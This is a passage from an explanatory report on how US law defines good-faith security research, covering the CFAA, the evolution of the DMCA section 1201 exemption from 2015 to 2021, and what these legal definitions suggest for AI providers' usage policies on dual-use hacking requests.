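# What legal definitions of good-faith security research can teach AI usage policies

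## What counts as good-faith security research?

Good-faith security research means looking for flaws in devices, programs and networks in order to get them fixed. Attackers look for the same flaws using the same methods. Someone who asks an AI model to "find a way past the login on this router" may be an engineer testing a product before it goes on sale, or may be parked outside a stranger's house, trying to break into their network. Requests like this are dual-use, meaning that an answer that helps a defender also helps an attacker.

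US officials have been trying to define good-faith security research for more than 25 years, starting in copyright law. Prosecutors and European legislators took up the question later. Providers, the companies that run AI models and set the rules for their use, now have to answer it too, with much less guidance.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what a system should prevent, such as a router login page that accepts an empty password. An exploit is the code or series of steps that uses the flaw to gain access. Honest researchers write exploits too, because a working one shows that the flaw is real. In a penetration test, the owner of a system hires people to attack it under an agreement that sets the scope, meaning the targets they may attack and the methods they may use. A bug bounty program is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in an organization's systems.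 Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public.

Penetration testers and bug bounty hunters have permission before they start, usually in writing. But a lot of research begins without permission, and this is where the legal trouble starts. For example, someone might buy a device, take it apart, and find a flaw the manufacturer never asked anyone to look for.

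### Why honest research can break the law

Two US statutes matter most, and the older is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law*, a primer on the act, lists seven categories of prohibited conduct. The broadest, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information from a "protected computer". The term includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, even one abroad, so in practice it covers almost anything with an internet connection.

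That offense does not require an intent to do harm. Congress exempted police and intelligence agencies, but not researchers. Attempts are also punishable. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the person acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Victims can also sue, for instance when they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating the intrusion counts toward that sum. A company could therefore reach the threshold by hiring consultants to investigate a break-in that damaged nothing.

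The other statute is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Its section 1201, reproduced in full in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, bans circumvention, which means getting past an access control without the copyright owner's authority. An access control is a technical lock such as encryption or a password check. Congress wanted to encourage copyright owners to release their works in digital form. The examples in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026), a guide for the public, involve entertainment, such as decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorized device or bypassing the password on a music streaming service. But copyright also protects computer programs, and most electronic devices now contain one, so the ban can also cover the software inside a router.

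A researcher can violate section 1201(a) without copying anything, because a claim under it does not require copyright infringement, as the treatise chapter *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* notes. The result is a little strange. Breaking a lock that controls access is unlawful in itself, even if the person only looks around. Yet under the same section a person may break a lock that only prevents copying, and is liable only if the copying that follows is infringement.

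The two statutes also differ in whose permission matters. Under the CFAA it is usually the computer owner's, and under section 1201 it is the copyright owner's. An engineer who buys a router owns the device, so the CFAA does not prevent her from testing it at home. Section 1201 may, because the manufacturer normally still holds the copyright in the software or licenses it from whoever does. If the router belongs to a neighbor, both statutes can apply.

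### Who decides on exemptions

Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into section 1201. One covers security testing, but only if the computer's owner or operator authorizes it and the testing does not violate any other law, including the CFAA. For everything else, Congress set up the triennial rulemaking, which is held every three years to grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention.

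The Librarian of Congress makes the final decision. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, runs the proceeding and makes a recommendation after consulting the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current round, members of the public first file petitions. Three rounds of written comments follow (supporters, opponents, then replies), and then public hearings. Petitioners must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of a class of works over the next three years. The Librarian must weigh, among other factors, how the ban affects research and how circumvention affects the market for the works.

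An exemption lapses after three years unless someone petitions to renew it, and renewal leaves its wording unchanged. Renewal is quick when there is no "meaningful opposition", meaning evidence that the record behind the exemption no longer holds. Nobody opposed renewing the security research exemption in the 2024 round, where petitioners pointed to professors' work on flaws in voting machines and in devices that the financial industry relies on. The next renewal looks just as safe. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists good-faith security research among the exemptions up for renewal, and on October 28, 2026 the Register announced plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair. If the Librarian agrees, the renewed exemption will run from October 2027 to October 2030, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth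 Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

Researchers depend on this process partly because a challenge to the statute itself failed. In 2016 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued on behalf of two people, one of whom was a security researcher, according to the News/Media Alliance, a trade group that backed the law. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in August 2024. It held that section 1201 regulates conduct, not speech, as Mondaq's *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA* reports, and also upheld the Librarian's rulemaking power. Congress may still reorganize the office that runs the proceeding. In June 2026 the House passed by voice vote H.R. 6028, which would "fundamentally change" the Copyright Office, according to Techdirt's *Congress Just Rushed Through A Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (2026).

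One limit of the rulemaking bears on AI. The Librarian cannot grant exemptions from Section 1201's separate ban on "trafficking", which includes providing a technology or service designed mainly for circumvention. A researcher may therefore hold an exemption while the person who supplies the tool does not. In *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World*, written for NTIA, Zambrano Ramos (2024) complained that this leaves it unclear how far a third party may help someone who has an exemption. That uncertainty matters to an AI provider whose model writes the bypass for a user.

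### The current definition

The Librarian's current rule, in the Federal Register (2024), defines good-faith security research as accessing a computer program in a way that satisfies three elements:

1. Purpose. The person acts "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, and the work must be "good-faith" work.
2. Avoiding harm. The work takes place "in an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
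3. Use of the findings. The information that comes out of the work "is used primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or of the people who use them. Nobody may use or keep it in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

Meeting the definition is not enough to qualify for the exemption. The person must also meet one of two further conditions, which concern the target (the device, program, account or network under test):

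- The device condition: the program runs on a "lawfully acquired device or machine", and the researcher gets past the lock on that device.
- The permission condition: the program runs on a computer, system or network whose owner or operator has given authorization.

Researchers need to meet only one of these conditions. An engineer who bought a router from a shop needs nobody's permission under this rule, and a consultant with permission to test a hospital's network does not have to own it. Successive rulemakings have changed these conditions considerably since the exemption began.

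Much of what the three elements cover depends on individual words. "Solely" in element 1 excludes a person who wants to fix the router and also read a housemate's traffic. "Primarily" in element 3 is looser, and seems to leave room for a researcher who also gets a conference talk or a fee out of the findings. Element 2 depends on how the researcher designed the work, so its wording could cover a careful test that goes wrong but would exclude a reckless one that happens to hurt nobody. When the Department of Justice adopted nearly the same definition in 2022 for deciding whom to charge under the CFAA, it replaced the copyright rule's "environment" with "manner". "Environment" suggests a laboratory, or at least a device cut off from other people's data, so "manner" better fits research on a live website, where the researcher has no separate place to work.

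The definition is partly circular because it uses the term "good-faith" to explain what good-faith research is. It sets no requirements for who the researcher is, such as a degree, employer or professional license, so an amateur who meets the elements qualifies just as a professor does. It also does not expressly require the researcher to report the flaw to the manufacturer.

The exemption lifts only the section 1201 ban. The rule expressly states that it is not a safe harbor (a rule that shields conduct from legal action if stated conditions are met) from other laws, and it names the CFAA as one of them. Research can meet all three elements and still be a federal crime if the computer's owner never agreed to the test.

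### Judging a request before the act

A usage policy is a provider's published set of rules on what people may use its models for. Its rules on hacking have much the same purpose as the copyright definition, which is to rule out break-ins while leaving room for research. To enforce the policy, providers train the model to decline some requests (a refusal). They also run classifiers, which are separate automated systems that score the user's request or the model's answer for signs of prohibited use and can block the answer or flag the conversation. Finally, they review accounts by having staff or software look for patterns across flagged conversations, and can then warn the user or restrict or close the account.

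Refusals and classifiers work within seconds, before the user has done anything with the answer. A prosecutor judges a case after the act, or at least after an attempt, with evidence such as server logs, a seized laptop, messages to friends, and perhaps an email describing the flaw to the manufacturer. The Justice Department's example of bad faith is a person who discovers vulnerabilities in devices in order to extort their owners. That case is easy to judge once the person has demanded money, but before then the same work may have looked exactly like research.

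Element 3 shows the difficulty most plainly in the router request. It concerns what someone does with the findings, and no findings exist yet when the request reaches the model, so even a careful reading of the conversation cannot establish whether the element is met. Element 1 is somewhat easier to assess because people do reveal their purposes, but an attacker who knows the policy can describe an honest purpose as fluently as a researcher can.

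The provider has some advantages over a prosecutor. It can ask a question before it answers, give only part of the help, or watch how the conversation develops. A refusal is also much less serious than a conviction, so weaker evidence can justify it. But the provider cannot wait for the facts, because refusing is also a decision, and it may leave the flaw in the product if the user is the engineer. If the provider helps the wrong person, closing the account afterwards will not take back a working exploit.

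Researchers also have to apply the definition when they decide whether to run a test. They know why they want to get past the login and who owns the router. The provider also has to decide before the act, but often has only the user's word for both.

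## Whose device may be tested, and with whose permission?

Under the current copyright rule, a researcher may bypass the digital lock on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator has agreed to the test. The Copyright Office developed that wording in stages between 2006 and 2021. At each stage, researchers had to say which conditions stopped their work, manufacturers had to defend those conditions, and the Register had to explain which side she believed. Anyone copying the conditions into a usage policy can learn from these arguments which ones researchers could apply before starting work.

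### The permanent exemption

Section 1201(j), the permanent exemption for security testing, requires authorization from the owner or operator. Congress wrote it out of concern that the ban on circumvention "could be construed to inhibit legitimate forms of security testing", according to comments that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, submitted to the Copyright Office (CDT (2018)). Testers who have authorization and comply with other laws may still not qualify, because the exemption also depends on how they handle their findings, for instance whether they use them "solely" to promote the owner's or operator's security or share them directly with the developer.

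The congressional report on the bill compared security testing to testing a door lock. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2018), the Acting Register's recommendation for that year's round, quotes the passage. A shopper may test a lock in the store if the store agrees, or buy it and test it at home however she likes. Once the lock is on somebody else's door, she needs the consent of the person whose property it protects.

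The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015) records researchers' complaints that the statute did not work well for them. Matthew Green, a professor who later sued over the ban, pointed out that section 1201(j) covers access to "a computer, computer system, or computer network". Researchers often study a program, and it was unclear whether that counted. If the program runs on many kinds of device, it is also hard to say who "the owner or operator" is, and an owner who can be found may refuse for bad reasons. CDT raised the case of the "accidental researcher", who finds a flaw while doing something else and so has no chance to ask permission first.

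The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that a researcher who publishes a flaw to advance the field is not using the findings "solely" for the owner's security. And because section 1201(j) lists factors to weigh instead of setting a fixed test, researchers could not tell in advance whether it would cover them. Opponents replied that nobody had shown the ban was holding back legitimate research, including research that section 1201(j) already covered.

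By then the Librarian had granted two exemptions for security research, one in 2006 for copy-protected music CDs and one in 2010 for video games on personal computers. Both covered only flaws that the locks themselves caused, such as copy protection that exposes the computer playing the disc to attack. By 2015 researchers wanted to examine all the software in a device, whether or not the lock caused the flaw.

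### The closed list of 2015

Green and a group of five other academics asked for an exemption covering software on every kind of device. EFF asked for one covering vehicles, and the Medical Device Research Coalition, a group of patients and researchers, asked for one covering medical devices.

Much of their evidence was about research that people had avoided. Charlie Miller, who studies vehicle security, testified that other researchers were interested in cars but stayed away because they feared section 1201. Jerome Radcliffe, who studies medical devices, took legal advice and then studied only the parts that had no lock. The academics also explained why working under a manufacturer's permission was a poor substitute. Steven Bellovin said his university barred him from accepting a grant that let an outside party block publication.

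The opponents included General Motors, the tractor maker John Deere, the medical device trade group AdvaMed and the software trade group BSA. GM argued that publishing how a car's software works could lead even well-meaning owners to modify their cars unsafely. The government was also divided. According to a separate U.S. Copyright Office document from the 2015 round, NTIA endorsed broad exemptions, the Environmental Protection Agency opposed them, and the Department of Transportation had "substantial reservations".

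The resulting rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2015) on October 28, granted much less than the academics wanted. Its conditions on the target were:

- The device had to be "lawfully acquired".
- It had to belong to one of three categories: devices designed primarily for individual consumers (a category that included voting machines), motorized land vehicles, or medical devices designed for whole or partial implantation, along with their personal monitoring systems. No patient could be using the medical device or go on to use it.
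- The circumvention could not "violate any applicable law", including the CFAA.

Researchers also had to wait twelve months before starting, except on voting machines, so that agencies responsible for matters such as vehicle safety had time to react.

The list mostly reflects which devices the petitioners offered evidence about, rather than a judgment about which are safe or important enough to test. One petition mentioned nuclear power plants, industrial control systems and air traffic control, but the later submissions concentrated on webcams, smoke alarms, cars and voting machines. The Register found that nobody had made a case for access to other types of software, so she left them out. She also noted that nobody had explained why researchers could not study critical systems with authorization.

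The condition on other laws came from section 1201(j), which the Register wanted to follow where she could. Its purpose is clearer in the vehicle repair exemption she recommended in the same round, where she added a similar condition so that nobody could use the exemption to tamper with emissions controls.

### Owning a device and owning its software

Several people can hold different rights in one device, such as the heating controls of an office building, so "lawfully acquired" does not necessarily mean "owned".

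| Role | What that person holds | In the office building |
|---|---|---|
| Device owner | Title to the hardware | The landlord |
| Owner of a copy of the software | Title to that one copy, much as a reader owns a book | The landlord, if the vendor sold the copy outright |
| Licensee | Permission to use a copy on the vendor's terms | The landlord, if the vendor only licensed the copy |
| Operator | Day-to-day control of the system | A facilities company |
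| Copyright owner | The exclusive rights in the program itself | The vendor |

Whether researchers own a copy of a program or only license it matters because section 117 of the Copyright Act covers only owners. It lets them duplicate or adapt the program for backup, or when that is an essential step in using it with a machine. Researchers often copy a program onto another computer to analyze it, which section 117 may make lawful if they own the copy.

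It can be hard to tell who owns a copy. The leading cases are two appeals court decisions, *Krause v. Titleserv* (2005) and *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), but the Register considered the law uncertain. EFF argued that car buyers own the software in their cars under either decision, since they are free to keep, resell or scrap the car. It could find written licenses only for entertainment systems and for telematics, which combine satellite tracking with wireless communication. GM's witness conceded that it would be "very difficult, if not impossible" to have license agreements for all the control units in a vehicle. The Register concluded that car owners may well own most of that software.

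The result for voting systems was the opposite. In 2018 three vendors said that they license election software to state and local governments and restrict its transfer. A researcher who bought a used system from a county might therefore own the machine but not the copy of the program inside it. The Acting Register decided that ownership depends on the facts of each relationship, and that researchers had not shown that device owners generally own the software too. She relied instead on fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying for purposes such as research and teaching.

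This affected how the exemption could be worded. In 2015, NTIA had proposed text that covered circumvention by "the owner of the copy of the computer program", or with that owner's permission, and Green offered it as a starting point in 2018. The text was meant to be more generous than the existing rule, and in most respects it was, but it would have made every researcher answer the ownership question that the Register herself could not answer in general. The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section, which advises on the rulemaking, preferred the condition "lawfully acquired", and the Acting Register kept it.

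### How the list opened in 2018

In 2018, CDT, Green, and the professors Edward Felten and J. Alex Halderman petitioned for changes. Felten and Halderman wanted the Office to remove the device list and the "lawfully acquired" condition, among other limits. They said the rule gave no standard for deciding whether a device was "primarily designed for use by individual consumers". The rule also excluded systems that needed testing, such as building automation, commercial networking equipment and traffic control systems.

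Objectors included carmakers, software companies, voting system vendors and a national association of state election officials. Some said an exemption for all software was too broad for the statute, which allows exemptions only for "a particular class" of works. The Acting Register disagreed because the rule would still cover only security research on computer programs.

BSA asked again why researchers could not simply get the copyright owner's permission. Halderman replied that, in his experience with voting machines, some local governments had wanted independent tests but were refused permission, while others never asked because they were sure they would be refused. The Acting Register accepted that a copyright owner "may be unwilling" to let outsiders test its program. This is a fairly strong argument against making the manufacturer's consent a condition of good faith, because the manufacturers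 with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse.

The vendors also argued that copyright law was not the real obstacle, because only governments had the election software and a researcher who accessed it without permission might be violating computer crime laws anyway. The Acting Register replied that a local government might invite a researcher to test the software, in which case those laws need not prevent the research. She left public safety to the agencies responsible for it. The Justice Department had told her that copyright law was "ill-suited" to protecting elections or road users.

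The Acting Register removed the list but kept "lawfully acquired". Felten and Halderman had described a case in which a buyer breaks a vendor's contract by reselling a machine to a researcher who knows nothing about the contract, and the vendor then claims that the researcher acquired it unlawfully. The Acting Register pointed out that no such dispute had come up, but she explained that she read the phrase to mean that the acquisition must not violate the law. The researcher does not have to own the device or the software in it. She also agreed with the Justice Department that contract terms restricting how people use the hardware should not decide who qualifies. Her explanation answered most of the objection.

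Removing the list created a new problem, because nobody "acquires" a building's control system to test it. The Acting Register had to decide whether researchers should need permission from the owner or operator of such a system. The petitioners had testified that they always ask. Their only real example of a project where asking was impractical was internet-wide scanning, in which researchers make a few harmless connection attempts to very large numbers of public computers. But Halderman could say only that such a connection "might be construed" as getting past an access control, so it was unclear whether scanning needed an exemption.

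On that evidence she added the permission condition, borrowing the phrase "authorization of the owner or operator" from section 1201(j) and citing the door-lock passage. She left out the factor about using the findings solely for the owner's or operator's security, so a researcher with a city's permission to test its traffic lights could publish results that help other cities, within the rule's separate limits on how researchers use what they find. The vendor's consent would not matter under section 1201, although the vendor holds the copyright in the software.

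### Why "any applicable law" stayed in 2018 and went in 2021

The petitioners had also asked the Office to drop the condition that research not violate other laws. TLPC, the University of Colorado clinic that represented Felten and Halderman, called those laws a "vast patchwork" in *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption* and said researchers might not know that some of them existed. Courts also disagreed about what the CFAA meant. A researcher who misjudged any of these laws could lose the copyright exemption and face liability twice for one act.

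Opponents replied that any uncertainty came from the other laws. If the CFAA already forbade a test, section 1201 was not what prevented it. The Acting Register found this persuasive in 2018 and noted that Congress had put the same condition in section 1201(j). She also gave weight to the Justice Department's warning that, without the reference to the CFAA, researchers might think the copyright exemption protected them from hacking charges. The department wanted to keep that reference but would not have objected to removing only the words "any applicable law".

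NTIA had already suggested avoiding this by replacing the condition with a reminder that other laws still apply. The Acting Register rejected the suggestion, but three years later her successor accepted much the same idea.

In the meantime, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021), Halderman and others petitioned again to remove this condition and several others. Rapid7, a security company, made this condition its priority and proposed replacement text stating that research that qualifies for the exemption "may nevertheless incur liability under other applicable laws". ACT, a trade group for app developers, objected that the petitioners had not proved any actual harm. A coalition of copyright industry groups warned that some people would treat the exemption as a defense to other offenses.

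This time the Justice Department supported removing the condition. It now accepted that a notice would warn researchers just as well, and it argued that the condition did harm. A minor or accidental breach of an unrelated law that carried little or no penalty in practice could expose someone to much heavier liability under section 1201. The phrase "any applicable law" also included foreign laws, some of them obscure or in conflict with US law. The department asked only for an added sentence saying that the exemption is not a safe harbor or defense. The Register agreed, and the Librarian adopted the change in the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021).

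There was little new evidence of harm. Halderman testified that a junior colleague had been discouraged from pursuing a project because others worried about legal violations that could trigger liability under section 1201. The rest was mostly argument about what might happen, much of which the Office had heard in 2018. The biggest difference was that the Justice Department had changed its position, and the Register said that she placed "considerable weight" on this. So the 2021 decision does not prove that the condition stopped much research, and the case against the condition rests more on how it worked.

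Other laws would have stayed in force without the condition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2018) stated that people using any of the exemptions "must still comply with other applicable laws". Under the statute, an exemption is also no defense to a claim under other provisions of copyright law. The condition added a copyright penalty for breaking some other law. Green had told the Office in 2015 that civil damages could reach $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and that criminal penalties could reach $500,000 and five years in prison. Halderman and his co-petitioners also said that a copyright owner who wanted to silence a critic could sue over a breach that had nothing to do with copyright.

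Researchers could do little to protect themselves in advance. To be sure of qualifying, they would have had to check the CFAA, the Wiretap Act, federal and state privacy laws, the contract law of every state, and possibly the laws of other countries. Courts had not agreed on some of the answers. The petitioners also observed that the authorities generally tolerate some technical violations of the CFAA, so researchers could not learn from the statute alone what would get them into trouble. Rapid7 (2021) exaggerated when it complained that the rule had required compliance with every law "in the whole world, no matter how obscure", since the law had to be "applicable". But deciding which laws apply takes a lawyer, and Rapid7 told the Office that the burden fell most heavily on independent researchers, who often do not have one.

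The "any applicable law" condition was a poor way to identify dishonest researchers, though there is a respectable argument for it. A person who commits a crime during a test does not look much like an honest researcher, and it seems odd for one part of federal law to approve what another part forbids. But the condition treated someone who broke into a hospital the same as someone who overlooked a minor foreign regulation, and the purpose and harm conditions already dealt with the hospital break-in.

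The permanent exemption in section 1201(j) still protects researchers only if they obey other laws, because only Congress can amend it. The temporary exemption kept its 2021 wording in the 2024 rulemaking, in which the Copyright Office rejected a separate request about research on AI models, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

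### Testing websites

The phrase "lawfully acquired" drew objections again in 2021. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, pointed out that people who test websites never possess the machines the sites run on. NTIA now wanted the phrase removed as well. The Justice Department wanted to keep it because it excludes devices obtained by theft or fraud.

The Register kept the condition and offered guidance instead. She wrote that a researcher does not need to acquire a web server and meets the condition with "authorized access to the website housing the program". That phrase is ambiguous. A customer with a password has authorized access to a shopping site, but the shop has not agreed to let customers attack it. The rule requires that the circumvention take place with the owner's or operator's authorization, which suggests that permission to log in is not enough. It is safer to get permission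 for the test itself.

Opponents suggested that bug bounty programs already met the need. The Register answered that these programs are limited in scope and generally allow circumvention only in circumstances the copyright owner approves. They are useful as evidence of permission, but they don't help a researcher test a product whose maker has not invited testing.

### An insulin pump and a building's controls

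Two cases show how much the changes mattered. In one, an engineer buys an insulin pump to look for flaws in its software. In the other, a client hires a consultant to test the heating and door controls of its office building. Both tests are assumed to meet the rule's conditions on harm, purpose and use of the findings.

| Text | The engineer's pump | The client's building |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Exempt if no patient uses the pump, then or later, and the circumvention breaks no other law | Not exempt |
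| 2018 | Exempt if the circumvention breaks no other law | Exempt with the owner's or operator's permission, if the circumvention breaks no other law |
| 2021 | Exempt | Exempt with the owner's or operator's permission |

The 2015 list included the pump because its needle and tubing go into the body, which made it a partly implanted device. After the twelve-month delay, the engineer could test it as long as nobody was wearing it or would wear it later. A patient who wanted to examine her own pump and then put it back on did not qualify. The 2018 text dropped that restriction and the rest of the list, although testing a pump in use could still violate the condition on harm.

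The other-laws condition was harder for her to satisfy. Suppose she gets past the pump's encryption by recording its radio signals, which a state privacy law might forbid. Under the 2015 and 2018 texts, if a court ruled that the recording broke the state law, she would also lose her copyright exemption, years after doing the work. Under the 2021 text, she would be liable for the recording but would keep the exemption.

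The researcher still has to show that the pump was lawfully acquired. A stolen pump would not qualify. A license in the box that forbids reverse engineering should not matter, given the Acting Register's 2018 explanation. A secondhand pump from an online auction could be a harder case if some law restricts who may sell medical devices, and she may not know how the seller got it. The exemption therefore still depends partly on other laws and on facts she may be unable to check.

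The 2015 exemption did not cover the consultant's test. Building controls were not on its list of devices, and he had not acquired them, so his client's written permission made no difference. He could have turned to section 1201(j), which suits a paid test for a client better than it suits almost any other kind of research. But he might have lost that protection by giving a conference talk about the flaw, because he would no longer have been using the findings solely for the client's security.

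Since 2018 the client's permission has been enough if the client owns or operates the system. Suppose the client is a tenant who adjusts the heating every day, but the lease leaves control of the system with the landlord. The consultant has a signed agreement and no reason to doubt it. If the tenant turns out to be neither the owner nor the operator, the consultant does not qualify under any version of the rule, including the 2021 version. Similarly, if the controls connect to a server that the vendor runs, the client can permit tests on its own equipment but not on the server.

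## What must researchers do about harm and disclosure?

To qualify for the copyright exemption, a researcher must have the right device or the right permission, set up the work to avoid harm, and make acceptable use of what she finds. The Copyright Office wrote the last two conditions in 2015, and researchers asked it to cut them back in 2018.

### The "controlled environment"

The 2015 rule required researchers to work "in a controlled environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2015 recommendation, the issue came up at the hearings partly because of news reports that a researcher had apparently tested a commercial airliner's systems in flight without authorization. When the Office asked the petitioners whether they wanted an exemption for work on "live" systems, none did. Matt Blaze, one of the academics behind the petition,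 said that "nobody advocates that here". Green wrote afterwards that researchers acting in good faith "never conduct research on live systems actively protecting critical infrastructure", on implants inside patients, or on vehicles in ordinary use.

That July, after the hearings, *Wired* reported that hackers had remotely disabled a Jeep on a highway with its reporter inside. The flaw gave an attacker control of the steering and brakes, and Chrysler recalled more than 1.4 million vehicles, according to CDT. Academic researchers had found similar flaws under more controlled conditions. The case is awkward for both sides because the petitioners had just disowned tests on public roads, yet the hackers' findings led to the recall.

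In 2018, Felten and Halderman asked the Office to drop the condition, saying the rule did not explain what made an environment "controlled". If the word meant a laboratory, the rule excluded field research, which examines how systems such as building controls and voting machines behave in real surroundings. They distinguished such research, done with careful precautions, from testing a voting machine during an election, which they did not propose. They also said the unclear wording often led them to avoid research they considered necessary.

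Joint Creators II, a coalition of copyright owners, complained that the petitioners wanted to "delete nearly every limitation" in the exemption. Carmakers and election system vendors accused researchers of going back on what they had said in 2015. Even Consumers Union, a consumer group that supported other parts of the request, thought this condition might be "particularly important for ensuring safety and security". But BSA and Joint Creators II also argued that the condition had never required a laboratory, only responsible practice, a reading that leaves the word "controlled" with no clear purpose.

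The Justice Department advised that minimizing harm sometimes requires testing outside a laboratory. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2018 recommendation, the department suggested clarifying that researchers must work "with reasonable consideration for risks of harm". NTIA wanted to remove the whole condition. The Acting Register deleted only the word "controlled" from it. She called this a technical clarification, not a substantive change, although she also found that the word had kept researchers away from legitimate projects.

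### Judging the plan

Because the environment must be "designed" to avoid harm, the condition depends on the researcher's plan, whatever the result.

For example, a consultant tests the door controls of a client's office building on a Sunday, with a guard at each exit and a manual override ready. A door jams anyway, and a cleaner whom nobody expected spends an hour in the stairwell. The consultant still has a good claim to the exemption. A second consultant who runs the same test at noon on a working day without telling anyone should not qualify, even if nothing goes wrong, because he took no precautions.

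A condition based on results would be much harder on honest researchers than one based on precautions, which they can check before they start. They look for unknown flaws, so some of their tests will have effects that nobody predicted, and they could not tell beforehand whether their results would qualify.

It is somewhat unclear how careful the plan has to be. Read literally, "any harm" is an impossible standard, since no plan can rule out every accident. The rule did not adopt the Justice Department's milder wording about reasonable consideration. But the Acting Register said that deleting "controlled" would achieve the clarification the department wanted, which gives a court good reason to require only reasonable care.

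Whether researchers may test live systems is also less clear than the 2015 hearings suggest. When the Acting Register found that the research was likely to be fair use, she relied on the petitioners' assurances that it would not risk injury or involve voting systems during an election or vehicles on public roads. The rule does not mention live systems. Since 2018 it has covered tests of a network with the operator's permission, and some networks, such as a hospital's, are in use day and night. So live use alone can hardly disqualify a test, though it calls for much greater precautions.

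### What the statute says about findings

A careful test can still lead to harm if the researcher gives the results to the wrong people. Congress dealt with this in two permanent exemptions, section 1201(j) on security testing and section 1201(g) on encryption research, which both list factors for a court to weigh. The temporary exemption has fixed conditions instead, and it borrows only part of the statutory wording.

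| Issue | Section 1201(j) | Section 1201(g) | Temporary exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the developer or copyright owner | Sharing findings directly with the developer counts in the tester's favor | The researcher must try to get permission first; a court also considers whether and when she gave notice of her findings | No requirement |
| Use of the findings | Using them solely for the owner's or operator's security counts in the tester's favor | Spreading them in a way likely to advance encryption technology counts in her favor | She must use them primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or their users |
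| Help to wrongdoers | A court considers whether she handled the findings so as not to facilitate infringement or other violations of law, including breaches of privacy or security | Spreading them in a way that facilitates such violations counts against her | She must not use or keep them in a way that facilitates copyright infringement |

The first two entries for section 1201(j) are alternatives within a single factor, so either one satisfies it. Under section 1201(g), a court must also consider whether the researcher studies encryption, works in the field, or has training or experience in it. Green objected that the test was vague for both professionals and amateurs, and hard for them to apply before doing the work.

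Researchers had a practical reason to dislike rules about permission and notice, because a company that hears about research may try to stop it. Green gave the Office two examples. The Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry body, publicly challenged researchers to break its protections for digital music, then threatened to sue those who succeeded and planned to present their results. Texas Instruments contacted officials at researchers' universities to try to block disclosure of flaws in one of its products. GM fairly pointed out that the second attempt had failed, but a researcher without a university's support might well have given in.

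### Proposals to require notice

In 2015, opponents of the exemption argued that if the Register granted it, she should require researchers to tell the software developer or manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public. This would give the company time to fix the flaw before criminals learned of it. BSA said that telling the company first was already the "norm", and that researchers had done so in every example the petitioners relied on.

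Some supporters of the exemption, however, opposed a disclosure requirement. CDT said it was unnecessary because good-faith researchers already followed published guidelines. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argued that companies could ignore flaws if researchers were not free to publish them. Green said that making researchers wait for some period after telling the vendor before they could publish would restrict constitutionally protected speech, and that the government would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

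Other supporters would have accepted a flexible standard. Blaze said cases differ and it is sometimes better to warn the public immediately. Several commenters suggested relying on two international standards for handling vulnerabilities, ISO 29147 and ISO 30111. When opponents objected that these standards were proprietary and not publicly available, the academics drafted a set of practices that they said closely followed the standards.

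Some of the arguments for notice were in effect arguments for banning publication. GM said that even advance notice would leave drivers at risk, because many owners never bring their cars in for recall repairs. The Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade group, said that publication could endanger patients for the remaining life of an implant, perhaps 15 years, and that federal approval of a fix could take one to two years. By that reasoning, a waiting period of a few months would achieve very little, and researchers could hardly ever publish anything about a pacemaker.

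By the end of the proceeding, the opponents were not asking for a fixed rule either. They acknowledged the free-speech problem and agreed that the right time to disclose might depend on the flaw. They preferred the factors in section 1201(j), which CDT had asked the Office not to copy because they were ambiguous.

The Register did not require researchers to give notice or wait before publishing. (The twelve-month delay in the 2015 rule applied to starting most research, not to publishing it.) Instead, she added the condition that researchers not use or keep their findings in a way that facilitates copyright infringement. In 2018 the Acting Register explained that this wording, which follows section 1201(j), reflected what Congress had intended on disclosure.

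The issue came up again that year in a weaker form. The Auto Alliance, a carmakers' group, complained that researchers who publish detailed findings before contacting the developer "are informing bad actors as well as the general public". Election system vendors made a similar point. Both were defending the existing conditions on the use of findings. The Acting Register kept those conditions and did not add a duty to report. European legislators have since set reporting deadlines for manufacturers rather than researchers.

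The decision not to impose a duty to notify manufacturers was probably right. Giving notice is easy when a manufacturer is cooperative, and the evidence suggested that most researchers gave it anyway. A fixed rule would matter mainly when the manufacturer had gone out of business, was threatening to sue, or was ignoring a flaw that criminals were already using. In those cases, delay can leave users worse off.

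### The dispute over "solely" and "primarily"

The rule requires the researcher to get past the lock "solely" for good-faith security research, and to access the program "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a flaw. In 2018 researchers said this wording might exclude "scientific dialogue, academic peer review, and classroom teaching". A professor who breaks a lock partly to write a paper arguably has a second purpose.

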